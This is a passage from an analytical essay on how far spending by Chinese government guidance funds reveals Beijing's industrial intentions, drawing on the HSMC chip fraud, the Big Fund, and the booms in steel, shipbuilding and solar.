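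Some fund managers protect themselves by making a company promise to buy back its shares if it misses its targets. This makes the investment something like a loan, and Lin and Tang say it has led to a growing number of lawsuits. Managers may also hold on to bad investments because selling makes the loss official. Many funds' terms end between 2024 and 2028, and new share listings, their most profitable way out, have been harder to obtain since 2023. So a fund may still own shares in a chip company that its managers lost confidence in some time ago.

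Fear also affects the choice of industry. Lin and Tang argue that officials face less political risk if they lose money in an industry Beijing favours than if they lose it elsewhere. A former senior official quoted by Luong and colleagues made a similar point about state-owned companies, which can blame government policy if a guidance fund loses their money but would have to answer for losses in an ordinary investment fund. A portfolio full of chip and AI companies is therefore about as likely to reflect a manager's fear as enthusiasm for those industries.

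This helps explain why funds across China pursue much the same industries, even where they have no local advantage. At the Party's annual economic conference in 2025, Xi Jinping himself complained that some places saw others making chips and decided to make them too. His complaint is a good reason not to treat every local chip fund as part of a central plan.

### Target size and money raised

The most quoted totals for guidance funds are usually targets, which exceed the amounts raised or committed. In early 2020, 1,741 funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, about 43 per cent of their combined target of 11 trillion. At the end of 2023, according to figures accompanying Yue's article, investors had committed about 7 trillion yuan against a target of more than 13 trillion. Lin and Tang put commitments at more than 8 trillion yuan for over 2,000 funds at the end of 2024.

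Investors often pay their commitments in stages, as a fund finds companies to back, so the money committed can be well above the money received. The figures may also cover different sets of funds. For these reasons, they do not show that the funds had become much better at raising money.

A local government can easily announce a large target for a fund. One manager told a state-run newspaper in 2018 that his company had signed a contract to run a 10 billion yuan fund, but that the fund collapsed because the government couldn't afford its contribution. Funds that do raise money may not invest it. When national auditors checked a sample of provincial venture capital guidance funds in 2018, one in six had never made an investment.

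### The State Council's rules of 2025

In January 2025, the State Council (2025) published rules for government investment funds, an official category that includes guidance funds. The rules address most of the faults that Chinese investors and auditors had described for years. Governments may no longer set up funds to attract companies to their area. County governments must strictly limit new funds, and those that can afford one need approval from a higher level of government. The State Council also encouraged governments to reduce or abolish local reinvestment requirements, and told them not to judge a fund by the losses of a single project or year.

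The State Council assigned the NDRC, the economic planning ministry, to steer local funds away from industries with too much capacity. Provinces must list the industries their funds should support. Any national fund that uses central budget money needs the State Council's approval.

Many of these rules leave local governments some discretion. The ban on duplicate funds applies only "in principle", and the State Council encourages cities to drop their reinvestment rules but does not require it. It also told governments to keep paying what they had promised to existing funds, so money raised under the old arrangements will keep reaching companies for years. This makes the effect of the new rules hard to measure so soon.

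Later rules suggest that the problems have persisted. A year after the first set, Caixin's *China Overhauls State Investment Rules in Push for Tech Efficiency* (2026) reported that the sector still suffered from redundant projects and wasteful competition between regions. The credit-rating agency Dagong (2026), in *政策组合拳落地，政府投资基金迈入高质量发展新阶段*, summarised two further documents. In December 2025, ministries banned funds from disguising loans as share purchases and required provinces to file their industry lists with the NDRC. In June 2026, the State Council's office said that counties should in principle set up no new funds. The change for counties, from strict limits to a near-ban, suggests that Beijing is growing impatient, but the new rules don't prove that the first set failed, because Beijing often follows a general document with detailed ones.

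In December 2024, however, Beijing left the funds off a list of forbidden uses for special-purpose bonds, and Lin and Tang report that many local governments have since issued such bonds to raise capital for their funds. The central government seems to want fewer and better-run funds, but not necessarily less money in them.

An analyst can use the rules to judge whose motives a fund reflects. If a county now sets up an AI fund without approval from a higher level of government, local motives are the likely explanation. If the province approves the fund, its leaders share responsibility, but Beijing still may not have wanted it.

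### The Big Fund

The Big Fund, the central government's chip fund, is also a guidance fund. It raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204.1 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, according to *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development* (Lim, 2024). The third phase was about as large as the first two combined.

The Ministry of Finance held about 26 per cent of the first phase, worth roughly 36 billion yuan. The other main investors were the investment arm of China Development Bank (a state policy bank), the state tobacco company, China Mobile and a state investment company in Beijing. No private investors contributed. The ministry is also the largest shareholder in the third phase, alongside state-owned banks and investment firms with links to local governments.

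The Big Fund has had mixed results. It backed SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which made the advanced processor in a Huawei phone released in August 2023. Many analysts had thought American export controls would prevent this. A year earlier, China's anti-corruption agency had announced investigations of the fund's head and the chief executive of the company that managed its investments. In March 2024, prosecutors charged the chief executive with bribery.

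Corruption weakens the link between individual investments and central intent, because a manager who takes bribes may choose a company because it paid him. The size of the fund is better evidence of that intent, since central officials decided how much public money to put in before any manager could misuse it.

Big Fund spending comes closer than city spending to meeting the conditions for revealed preference. National authorities chose the industry, and the finance ministry paid a large share with money it could have spent on something else. Central leaders also went ahead with a larger third phase after the scandals, knowing how badly some of the money might be spent.

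Some invented probabilities show how much this matters. Suppose a central government determined to build a chip industry would launch that third phase with a probability of 0.7, and a less committed one with a probability of 0.2. The likelihood ratio is 3.5, which moves an analyst from even odds to 78 per cent that the government is determined. The mayor of an ordinary city would have reasons to create a chip fund in either case, so the probabilities for a new city fund might be 0.6 and 0.5. That ratio is only 1.2, which moves the analyst from even odds to 55 per cent.

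The contrast has limits, because the Big Fund can sell its shares, perhaps at a profit, so its capital is not all a sacrifice. Beijing may also have pressed the banks and the tobacco company to take part, in which case they bear a cost that central leaders feel only indirectly. The fund is also small compared with the local ones. Its three phases raised about 687 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the 8 trillion that investors had committed to government investment funds by the end of 2024. Most of the money in the headline totals is therefore weaker evidence of central intent than the Big Fund's.

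Even a central fund's headline figure can combine money the central government is contributing with money it hopes to mobilise. Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025) reported that the NDRC and the finance ministry launched a national venture capital guidance fund in December 2025, with three regional funds around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta. Caixin's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025) gave the central contribution as 100 billion yuan and the amount it was meant to mobilise as 1 trillion yuan, so only the first figure shows how much the central government was prepared to spend.

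The Big Fund's investments are strong evidence that Beijing wants a domestic chip industry, but much weaker evidence of what it wants the chips for, since they can go into phones, cars and weapons as well as AI data centres. The fund's investments in AI developers are better evidence of Beijing's aims for AI, because central officials who only wanted chip factories would have little reason to fund AI developers.

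## What the failed chip projects of 2017 to 2021 revealed

While the Big Fund bought stakes in chipmakers, cities and districts backed new chip plants of their own, and several of the most expensive collapsed between 2018 and 2021. The largest was Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC), which announced a 128 billion yuan plant and never made a chip. Because the outcomes of these projects are known, an analyst can judge how useful the announcements were as evidence.

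### A plant in Wuhan

HSMC registered in November 2017 and planned to spend 52 billion yuan on a first stage and 76 billion on a second, according to Caixin's *Four Things to Know About China’s $18.5 Billion Failed Chip Champ* (2021). It planned to process 30,000 wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) a month with 14-nanometre technology and another 30,000 with 7-nanometre technology. Lower numbers mean more advanced chips, and no mainland Chinese company was making either kind at the time.

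HSMC was nominally a private company. Guangliang Lantu, a Beijing firm, held 90 per cent, and the government of Dongxihu, a district of Wuhan, held 10 per cent. Boyd's *Billion Dollar Heist*, a translation of an investigation by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, reports that Guangliang Lantu was four days old when it set up HSMC. None of the three people in charge had worked in chips. Li Xueyan had sold liquor and traditional medicine and opened a restaurant. Long Wei encouraged rumours that he had family ties to senior officials. Bao Enbao, who thought of the project, called himself Cao Shan and carried a business card identifying him as a vice-president of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker. He had never worked there and had only a primary-school education.

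Cao had already tried Guangzhou, Hefei, Chengdu, Nanjing and other cities without success. People who read HSMC as a sign of national policy can easily overlook these refusals. If each city independently had an 80 per cent chance of rejecting a bad project, a promoter who visited ten cities would still have an 89 per cent chance of being accepted by at least one. One acceptance is therefore compatible with officials across the country being fairly cautious.

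Dongxihu had its own reasons to back HSMC. A rival district across the city had backed Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which was on its way to making memory chips for smartphones. NPR's *A Cautionary Tale For China's Ambitious Chipmakers* reported that Wuhan was also building a cybersecurity park next to the HSMC site and wanted a flagship company for it. Local authorities expected 50,000 jobs and 60 billion yuan of output a year. The project's size was part of its appeal to officials competing for promotion, and Cao seems to have understood this. When an employee asked why HSMC didn't begin with older technology, Cao replied that a 65-nanometre plant would be worth only 8 billion yuan and a 14-nanometre one 120 billion.

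In the summer of 2019 HSMC hired Chiang Shang-yi, who had run research and development at TSMC, as chief executive. It also recruited about 50 veteran TSMC engineers at two to two and a half times their old pay, according to a Nikkei report cited in The China Project's *How China's would-be silicon savior became a debt-ridden disappointment* (2020). That December it received a lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on wafers, from the Dutch company ASML. District officials called it the only machine in China able to make 7-nanometre chips, but an industry source told Caixin that the state-backed chipmaker SMIC owned about ten like it.

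The famous executive, the experienced team and the rare machine all depended on one man's judgement of HSMC, though an outsider could reasonably have counted them as three signs of a serious company. Engineers told reporters that they had joined because of Chiang, and ASML sold the machine on the strength of his reputation. But HSMC had deceived Chiang too. A month after the machine arrived, the company mortgaged it, unused, for about 580 million yuan without telling him.

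By then the project was already in trouble. A subcontractor had sued over unpaid work worth 41 million yuan, and in November 2019 a court froze HSMC's bank account and 220,000 square metres of land for the project's second stage. In January 2020, unpaid builders stormed the district government's offices. Chiang resigned in June and later called his time there "a nightmare". At the end of July the district government reported a funding gap that could halt the project at any moment, and in November one of the district government's companies took full ownership of HSMC. The new owner considered finding other investors, but in February 2021 it told more than 240 remaining employees to resign.

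### Who paid

The press gave conflicting accounts of HSMC's money. The China Project wrote that the company had attracted 128 billion yuan of investment and subsidies. Peng, in *Have HSMC’s hundreds-of-billions chips been fried?*, wrote that 128 billion had vanished, while conceding that nobody knew how much had arrived. NPR reported debts of an estimated 128 billion. All three had apparently taken the announced total and reported it as money raised, lost or owed.

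The district's report put the shortfall at 112.3 billion yuan, so about 15.7 billion had come in. This fits the city planning commission's figure of 15.3 billion by the end of 2019, which TechNode reported along with a forecast of another 8.7 billion for 2020. Hardly any of that 8.7 billion can have arrived.

| Source of money | Promised or recorded | What reporters found |
|---|---|---|
| Guangliang Lantu, 90 per cent owner | 1.8 billion yuan | Paid nothing |
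| Dongxihu district, 10 per cent owner | 0.2 billion yuan at the start | Paid, and added about 8 billion in early 2019 |
| Central government | Nothing | Paid nothing, as HSMC never qualified |
| Unexplained part of the 15.3 billion | About 7 billion yuan | Possibly more district money, loans or non-cash items |

Gan's *Out of bargaining chips*, a second English version of the 36Kr investigation, is the source for the district's extra 8 billion. In Boyd's translation, the district was instead paying about 1.5 billion yuan a month by March 2019, which would explain much of the rest if the payments continued for long. In both versions, the district owned a tenth of the company but supplied all the share capital that anyone has traced. The private owner had risked nothing, yet an analyst who relied on the ownership records would have classed HSMC as mostly private investment.

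It is less certain where the money went. 36Kr calculated that HSMC should have had 12.4 billion yuan left after paying its contractors, but the company had little more than 10 million in July 2020. The calculation assumes that the whole 15.3 billion was cash. If the planning commission's figure included land or unpaid building work, the missing sum is smaller. Gu Wenjun, an analyst at the research firm ICwise, told TechNode that HSMC didn't seem to have received as much as it claimed. Some money did go to a consultancy run by Li's brother, which charged HSMC for training and technical documents.

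Contractors also financed the project without meaning to. The main builder, Torch, took out a 700 million yuan bank loan on HSMC's behalf and passed 435 million to the company in May 2019. By autumn 2020, HSMC owed three contractors about 756 million yuan, according to The Young Reporter's *No experience, no technology, no talent*.

HSMC never received central government money because it couldn't get onto the national list of chip projects, which would have given it access to billions of dollars. It was missing paperwork on land and environmental impact for its second stage, so its absence from the list doesn't prove that anyone in Beijing had spotted the fraud. Still, the central government had not funded a project that Hubei province named among its key projects in both 2018 and 2019.

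### Nanjing, Huai'an, Chengdu and Jinan

Joseph Lee, a Taiwanese entrepreneur, started Tacoma Semiconductor in Nanjing in 2015 with advice from the Israeli chipmaker Tower. Lee pledged to raise $3 billion. NPR found that the company raised 250 million yuan of a promised 2.5 billion. It went bankrupt in July 2020 with two unfinished buildings. Lee had also co-founded Dehuai in the smaller city of Huai'an in 2016 but sold his stake within the year, and Dehuai went bankrupt too.

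In both cases, as at HSMC, local governments paid in state money first, on the condition that the founders would match it. The founders never did, and because the public money had already been paid, the condition offered no protection.

Chengdu's partner was a real chipmaker, the American company GlobalFoundries. It held 51 per cent of a plant that the partners expected to cost $10 billion, and a city-owned investment company held the rest, according to South China Morning Post's *Intel shelves plan to take over GlobalFoundries’ abandoned chip plant in Chengdu*. In October 2018 the partners dropped the first phase, which would have used old 180- and 130-nanometre technology. GlobalFoundries (2018) cited market conditions and its own change of strategy. The plant never opened, and GlobalFoundries laid off its last 74 employees there in May 2020. The city asked for compensation, and GlobalFoundries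 set aside $34 million for it.

A co-founder of HSMC's Beijing parent set up Quanxin in Jinan in 2019, and it too recruited dozens of TSMC engineers. The China Project put Quanxin's government investment and subsidies at 59.8 billion yuan, but the same article described HSMC's announced total in much the same words, so this figure may also be an announced total.

The five plants in five cities had only three sets of promoters. An analyst who counted five independent decisions to enter the industry would have overestimated how many companies thought they could make chips in China. But five separate local governments were each willing to pay early for a plant whose total cost they could never have covered. Inexperience explains less about the failures than it might seem to, since GlobalFoundries had plenty of experience and left because its interests changed.

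### The planning agency's response

On 20 October 2020 a reporter asked the NDRC about unfinished chip plants. Its spokeswoman, Meng Wei, began with the industry's successes, including sales of 756.2 billion yuan in 2019, up 15.8 per cent. She then criticised companies with "no experience, no technology, and no talent" and the local governments that had "blindly" set up projects with them, according to CSET's English translation, *Transcript of the National Development and Reform Commission October Press Conference*.

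Meng announced four measures. The commission would guide where companies built major plants, to make the industry more concentrated. It would speed up the support package for chips and software that the State Council had issued that year. It would work with banks and investment funds to catch risky projects early. And it would hold people accountable for major losses, on the principle that whoever supports a project is responsible for it.

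The second measure is the most informative about intent, because it promised the industry more support during a scandal over wasted support. The fourth is ambiguous. It blames local governments, which suited the NDRC, and Meng did not discuss whether Beijing's own slogans and subsidies had set off the rush. But the flow of money at HSMC supports the claim that local officials had made that decision. The threat might not work, since the official who supported a plant may have moved on by the time it fails.

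Beijing's later actions are better evidence than anything said at the press conference. The 2021–2025 plan repeated the goal of self-sufficiency in chips, and the Big Fund later raised the third phase that Lim described.

### The chipmakers that lasted

Two memory makers that began in 2016 are now among the largest in the world. One of them, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) in Hefei, makes DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. In the third quarter of 2026 it had 9 per cent of global DRAM revenue, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and ranked fourth behind Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026). It listed in Shanghai in July, and by 4 August its market value was 3.68 trillion yuan, according to *CXMT emerges as fastest-growing DRAM supplier* (Chen, 2026).

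YMTC makes NAND flash, a type of memory that keeps data when the power is off. It shipped 14 per cent of the world's supply in the second quarter of 2026 and passed Japan's Kioxia to take third place (황, 2026, *CXMT 이어 中 YMTC도 IPO 본격화⋯6.8조원 조달 추진*). Its parent company has applied to raise 33 billion yuan in Shanghai. The exchange accepted the application on 21 August, which only starts the review (Nordqvist, 2026, *YMTC parent seeks 33 billion yuan in Shanghai IPO after profit surge*).

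CXMT's and YMTC's profits overstate their achievement because memory prices jumped. CXMT's third-quarter sales were about seven times those of a year earlier, but revenue across the whole DRAM market had grown nearly fivefold. YMTC's average price in the first quarter was 173 per cent above its 2025 average. Market share is a fairer measure because competitors also benefited from the higher prices.

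| Project | Backers | Technical base | Funding and stages | Central involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSMC | A city district, with a private owner who paid nothing | Hired engineers and a copied factory design | Public money first, most of the rest never arrived | No central money |
| Tacoma and Dehuai | City governments, with founders who raised little | Outside advice at Tacoma | Public money ahead of matching funds | No central investor reported |
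| GlobalFoundries Chengdu | The company and the city | An established chipmaker | First phase dropped before production | No central investor reported |
| YMTC | Tsinghua Unigroup (a state-linked chip group), Hubei province and the Big Fund | An existing Wuhan chipmaker, Xinxin | Simpler chips first, then denser ones | Big Fund from the start |
| CXMT | The city of Hefei and GigaDevice, a chip designer | GigaDevice, plus technology from a bankrupt German memory maker | First production in 2019, larger funding rounds afterwards | Big Fund joined later |

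YMTC and SMIC differed most clearly from HSMC in how they staged their projects. YMTC produced memory with 64 layers of cells before it announced a 128-layer chip in 2020. SEMI China's *中国 20 家 FAB 厂商 2019 年中期盘点* (2019) describes a similar approach at SMIC's new 14-nanometre plant in Shanghai, which would start with capacity for 3,500 wafers a month, go to 6,000 and then 9,000, and eventually reach 35,000. A backer who pays in such steps can stop after a failure. HSMC's stages were stages of construction, so the district could pay for a whole building without learning whether anyone could make a chip in it.

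Central government involvement separates the groups less clearly. CXMT looked like a local project in 2019, because Hefei had supplied most of the early money and the Big Fund had not yet invested. The fund may later have picked a company that was already succeeding, so its investment may have been as much a result of CXMT's success as a cause of it.

Central backing did not guarantee good management either. Tsinghua Unigroup, then YMTC's parent, failed to repay the principal on nearly $2.5 billion of bonds in 2020. Caixin's *China Sentences Former Chip Magnate to Death With Reprieve for Corruption* (2025) reports that its former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, received a suspended death sentence for corruption and embezzlement. YMTC survived both the default and Zhao's conviction, although in early 2021 a reader of the financial news might well have expected it to fail like HSMC.

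### What an analyst could have known in 2019

In late 2019, the announced totals for HSMC, Quanxin, Chengdu and Tacoma came to roughly 280 billion yuan, well above the 204 billion that the Big Fund raised for its second phase that year. An analyst who inferred from those totals that Beijing badly wanted a domestic chip industry would have been right. But Beijing had stated that goal in central documents for years, and the Big Fund's smaller sum was better evidence of it because it included central money.

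The announced total would have misled an analyst about China's chipmaking ability and Beijing's priorities. HSMC's plans implied that China would soon make 7-nanometre chips in Wuhan, but the first Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip sold in a Chinese phone came from SMIC in 2023. Ranking plants by announced cost would also have put HSMC near the top of a list of national champions, though it had no central government money, while plants that Beijing was funding could have ranked lower.

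Counting only the money received would have helped analysts judge capability, since it cuts HSMC's figure from 128 billion yuan to about 15 billion. But it would not have helped them identify which projects the central government backed, because 15 billion yuan is still a large sum and the total doesn't distinguish a district's money from a ministry's. For that, they needed to know who had paid.

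Much of this information was public before the collapse. Company records showed that the majority owner was a new firm with no history in chips and that it still owed its 1.8 billion yuan contribution. A Wuhan court had ruled against HSMC by September 2019. SEMI China's mid-year survey separated plants in production from those under construction, and reported that SMIC had moved in its first machine for 14-nanometre work. These checks required no inside information, though most required someone who could read Chinese and knew to look.

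Fraud in the failed projects is hardly evidence that Beijing's goal was insincere, though the abandoned sites made the whole campaign look hollow after 2020. Promoters like Cao go where governments are eager to pay, and districts were eager because they believed Beijing wanted chips. If central leaders had been indifferent, he would have found fewer willing local governments. Poor screening of the projects is also compatible with a strong desire for chips. Central leaders did screen projects for central funding, at least on paper, but they left local governments free to spend local money until the losses became embarrassing, which points to weak supervision or a tolerance for waste.

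The losses weren't total. Chiang became vice-chairman of SMIC in December 2020, and an HSMC engineer told the South China Morning Post that most of the company's engineers had found new jobs (*China's semiconductors*, 2021). According to Lin's *GF Chengdu tells the tale of abandoned semiconductor projects in China*, the Shanghai chipmaker Hua Hong was reportedly about to take over the Chengdu plant, which had stood idle for nearly five years.

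### The plants that made no headlines

HSMC is famous because its story involved an impostor, a celebrated engineer and a pawned machine. Plants that opened without such drama got much less attention. China Electronics News (2020) reported that most of the chip production and packaging lines started across the country in earlier years had begun or were increasing production during 2020, the year of the scandals. This trade paper has official ties and had reason to report good news, and a line can begin production and still lose money for years.

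The South China Morning Post counted more than ten high-profile failures over two years. More than 50 large chip projects were under way in the autumn of 2020, according to the headline of The Asia Business Daily's *Over 50 Major Semiconductor Projects Underway as of Last Month*. If the two groups don't overlap, about one project in six had failed. This estimate is very rough because many of the 50 had not yet had time to fail, and the two counts may define a large project differently.

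Some failures also go unreported. An investor told 36Kr that local governments that discover fraud tend to absorb the loss and stop talking about it, and 36Kr's own investigation later disappeared from the web. Comparing the failures with CXMT and YMTC also introduces bias, because those two are the best-known successes. With so few cases, almost any difference between the groups can look like the cause. A fairer test would follow every plant on a list drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes, such as SEMI China's mid-2019 list of 20 plants.

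## Testing the method on steel, ships, solar power and electric cars

A handful of chip plants is too small a sample to show how reliably investment reveals what Beijing wants. Steel, ships, solar panels and electric cars provide a broader test because each boom lasted for years and drew in far more companies. Four questions apply to each industry: what the central government said it wanted, who spent the money, what an observer would have inferred from the spending, and what later proved true.

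### Steel mills that Beijing tried to stop

Steel is the control case because it shows how much investment can happen without the central government's approval. For more than a decade, central leaders ordered limits on new mills while local governments kept building them.

In April 2004 the State Council sent investigators to a mill that Jiangsu Tieben Iron was building near the Yangtze. The project was to cost 10.6 billion yuan and produce 8.4 million tonnes a year, according to China Daily's *Illegal land use sinks iron project* (2004). It occupied 436 hectares illegally and had no environmental approval. The company had obtained large loans using forged documents, and some local officials had taken part in the illegal acts.

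Five years later the State Council was still trying to solve the same problem. China Daily's *China vows to curb industrial overcapacity* (2009) reported that the council had counted 58 million tonnes of steel capacity under construction, most of it "illegitimate". The council said it would approve no more projects or expansions, and more orders followed.

| Central instruction | What happened next |
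|---|---|
| 2009: cut output from 521 million tonnes to 460 million | Output rose to 577 million tonnes |
| 2010: stop approving new capacity, then about 800 million tonnes | Another 60 million tonnes opened by 2011 |
| 2011: reduce excess capacity (five-year plan) | Another 96 million tonnes opened by 2012 |
| October 2013: curb existing excess capacity | Another 70 million tonnes opened by 2014 |

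These figures come from *Chinese Steel Overcapacity*, in which the United Steelworkers, an American union, argues for trade protection, though the union took them mostly from industry statistics. They somewhat exaggerate local defiance, because the 58 million tonnes already under construction in 2009 could account for nearly all the capacity that opened in the year after the 2010 order, though not for the later additions as well.

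Some of the rules even encouraged building. Central steel policy set a minimum size for mills so that small, outdated ones would close. According to RANE (2009), a risk-analysis firm, inland leaders protected their mills by enlarging them because their careers depended on the mills' output and jobs. In 2013 the State Council complained that some local leaders had demolished old mills as ordered and then built bigger ones (Associated Press, 2013). Regional governments own most of the steel companies, and the South China Morning Post noted that companies that obeyed the limits feared losing market share to those that didn't.

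Central leaders wanted fewer steel mills, but after the 2008 financial crisis they also wanted roads and jobs quickly. Their stimulus paid for highways and other public works, which sent money to steelmakers and helped them resist Beijing's orders to cut production.

The United Steelworkers inferred from all this building that the Chinese government saw overcapacity "as a strategic interest and a driver of domestic social stability". The point about stability is plausible, since closing mills would have put people out of work. The point about strategy is weaker, because a government that valued spare steel capacity for its own sake would have had little reason to stop its provinces from building more. Investigating local officials in Jiangsu went further than was necessary if the orders were only a show for trading partners. The industry lost 64.5 billion yuan in 2015, according to Radio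 Free Asia's *China Stalls on Steel Capacity Cuts*.

Steel should change how analysts read other booms. Suppose the chance of a building boom is 0.8 when the centre wants one, and an analyst assumes it is only 0.1 when the centre doesn't. Seeing a boom then moves the analyst from even odds to 89 per cent that the centre wants it. If steel persuades the analyst that the second chance is more like 0.5, the same boom supports only 62 per cent. (The probabilities are invented.)

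### Ships and the subsidies that nobody published

Shipbuilding is a much clearer case of central support. In 2002 Premier Zhu Rongji said China hoped to become the world's largest shipbuilder by 2015. The five-year plan for 2006–2010 made shipbuilding a strategic industry, and a separate 2006 plan set targets for annual production in 2010 and 2015. Shipyards met both targets years early, and China became the largest producer in 2009.

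No official total exists for what this cost. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025) estimated it in *Industrial Policy Implementation* by applying something like revealed preference to the shipyards. If a yard sells a ship for less than it appears to cost to build, some form of help is probably lowering the yard's costs. The economists had quarterly records of orders and deliveries from 1998 to early 2014 for 266 Chinese, 108 Japanese and 46 South Korean yards, and annual accounts for the Chinese ones.

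They estimated three kinds of subsidy with a model of how yards make decisions:

1. A yard in the model takes orders until the cost of building a little more equals the price, less a small allowance for its own effect on that price. Its output therefore reveals its costs. From 2006 to 2008, Chinese yards behaved as if their costs had fallen by 14 to 18 per cent of the ship price, after allowing for steel prices, equipment and order books.
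2. A yard expands when it expects the extra capacity to earn back its cost. Chinese yards expanded as if someone else were paying 27 per cent of the cost of new equipment from 2006 to 2008, and 46 per cent from 2009.
3. A new company enters when a yard is worth more than it costs to set up. So many entered that subsidies must have covered about half the cost of entry in Liaoning province and nearly two-thirds in Jiangsu.

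The total for 2006 to 2013 was 624 billion yuan in the prices of 2000, compared with industry revenue of about 1,360 billion.

| Subsidy | Billion yuan | Share | Common forms | Return if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 431 | 69% | Cheap coastal land, faster licensing | 32% |
| Production | 156 | 25% | Cheap steel, export credit, loans to buyers | 50% |
| Investment | 37 | 6% | Cheap long-term loans, tax relief on equipment | 74% |

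The return is the lifetime profit that Chinese yards gained for each yuan of subsidy. With all three subsidies together, the return was only 18 per cent, because the entry subsidies attracted inefficient yards and the other two kept them in business. Barwick and colleagues estimated that 143 yards entered between 2006 and 2013, and that 64 would have entered without subsidies. China's share of the world market rose by more than 40 per cent as a result, mostly at the expense of Japan and South Korea.

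These estimates depend on the model, which would count anything else that lowered Chinese yards' costs after 2006 as a subsidy. However, the results for production changed little when the researchers used Japanese and South Korean yards as a comparison group. Some of the help, such as quicker paperwork for new yards, may have cost the government very little.

The 624 billion yuan combines subsidies from all levels of government, which is the bigger difficulty in judging the central government's intent. Local governments control land, and twelve provinces named shipbuilding a pillar or strategic industry in their plans for 2006–2010. Much of the largest subsidy may therefore have come from provinces and cities competing for shipyards. An analyst who treated the whole sum as what Beijing was willing to spend would probably overestimate its determination.

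Even when a policy's results are known, its purpose is harder to establish than the sector it targeted. Barwick and colleagues tested several possible reasons for China's shipbuilding policy. Shipyards had too little market power for China to win large profits from foreign rivals, and they found no sign that the industry's costs fell as it gained experience. Shipbuilding and related industries employed less than 0.1 per cent of China's workers and used less than 1.5 per cent of its steel.

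Trade and naval power remained possible aims. More ships made freight cheaper, which by a rough calculation raised China's trade by about 5 per cent, or $144 billion a year. Naval production also grew severalfold at state yards that built both merchant ships and warships. But these later benefits may not have been the original aims, and the naval data are thin. An observer who saw only new shipyards in 2007 could hardly have told whether China wanted more trade, a stronger navy or simply to be the largest shipbuilder.

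### The first solar boom

In *How Solar Developed from the Bottom-Up in China* (2023), the political scientist Jonas Nahm argues that local governments created China's solar industry, at least at first without guidance from Beijing. Many foreign observers have instead described the industry's rise as a central strategy. Scientists trained abroad came home and started companies with local support. Until 2009 the central government paid no subsidies for solar panels used in China, and manufacturers exported more than 90 per cent of what they made.

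Suntech was the most famous of these companies. Ball reports in *China's Solar-Panel Boom and Bust* that an investment arm of the city of Wuxi provided tens of millions of dollars in investments and loans to help Suntech expand. By 2008 China made 40 per cent of the world's solar cells. The decision to expand was made largely in places like Wuxi, so an observer who took that share as evidence of a central plan would have wrongly credited Beijing.

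In one of the central government's first big interventions in the solar industry, the NDRC and other ministries told banks in October 2009 not to finance new production of polysilicon, the material used to make most solar panels. China could already make 20,000 tonnes of it a year, and companies were building plants for another 80,000, according to *Solar industry is reined in* (Zhang, 2009). More than 50 companies in 20 provinces were building or expanding polysilicon lines. Suntech's success had also drawn other companies into the solar business, including a textile maker. The same curbs covered steel and shipbuilding, according to *China to Control Overcapacity in Some Industries* (China Chemical Reporter, 2009), so Beijing was trying to restrain three of these four industries at once.

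The government also planned to raise solar capacity from 50 megawatts in 2008 to at least 10,000 by 2020. But an NDRC official complained that nearly all the solar cells made with Chinese polysilicon went abroad, so China was in effect exporting the large amount of energy used to make them. Spending on factories could not have shown that Beijing favoured solar electricity but not every factory that served the solar industry.

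In 2010 the central government named solar a strategic emerging industry, and local officials and state banks took this as permission to lend more. Beijing Review (2013) reported that by the end of 2011 China had over 500 producers with 80 per cent of the world's capacity, and that property developers, dressmakers and food companies had entered the industry. European governments were cutting the subsidies that had created much of the demand. According to Trefis' *How Suntech's Bankruptcy Impacts China's Solar Industry* (2013), the State Council said in December 2012 that it would not prop up weak solar companies, and it did not rescue Suntech from bankruptcy the following March.

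The central government did help the solar industry as a whole by paying for more panels in China. Domestic installations rose from 4 per cent of production in 2010 to 15 per cent in 2013. Beijing clearly valued the industry by then, but this is weak evidence that it had planned to create it, because a government may protect jobs and factories that it would not have chosen to create.

Bankruptcies also don't prove that the original spending was a mistake. Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Ray of Hope?*, identified 78 solar subsidy policies that 43 of China's 358 cities introduced by 2020. They compared each city with a weighted mix of cities that had no such policy but had previously followed a similar trend. Patenting rose by 64 per cent in cities that adopted subsidies, and revenue, exports and the number of firms rose too.

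Some of those gains could have come from other cities' losses, so the researchers built a model that allowed for this and for the spread of knowledge. They estimated that local subsidies explained about half the fall in solar prices and 38 per cent of the rise in revenue. Each dollar of subsidy brought $1.65 of benefits to people in China, excluding environmental effects. Investors can lose heavily in a boom that still leaves the country better off, so their losses don't measure how much the government sacrificed.

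### The second solar glut

The data in that study end in 2020, when companies were starting another rapid expansion. Demand growth then slowed, and prices began to fall throughout the supply chain in late 2023. Wei (2026) reports in *资金博弈光伏周期底部，三季度主产业链亏损逾300亿* that 19 of the 22 main listed manufacturers lost money in the first nine months of 2026, and that the group's combined net loss was 31.4 billion yuan. LONGi, one of the largest, had reported twelve quarterly losses in a row.

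Unsold stock shows the glut better than company losses do. At the end of October, China held about 587,000 tonnes of polysilicon, enough to meet demand of about 90,000 tonnes a month for six and a half months with every plant shut. Lu (2026), in *光伏六巨头前三季度亏损250亿元*, reported that an industry association expected the plants to run at about 35 per cent of capacity that month. Many leading companies lost less in the third quarter than in the second, but China installed 54 per cent less solar capacity in the first nine months than in the same period a year earlier.

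An analyst who saw the new factories in 2022 could reasonably have inferred that Beijing wanted China to dominate solar manufacturing. China's share of the world market would have supported that inference, but the amount of capacity built would not, because by 2026 regulators were trying to push producers out of the industry.

### Electric cars and central cash

In 2014 Xi Jinping said that electric cars were the way for China to become a strong car-making country. The central government funded this aim itself, so the electric car boom comes closest to meeting the conditions for revealed preference.

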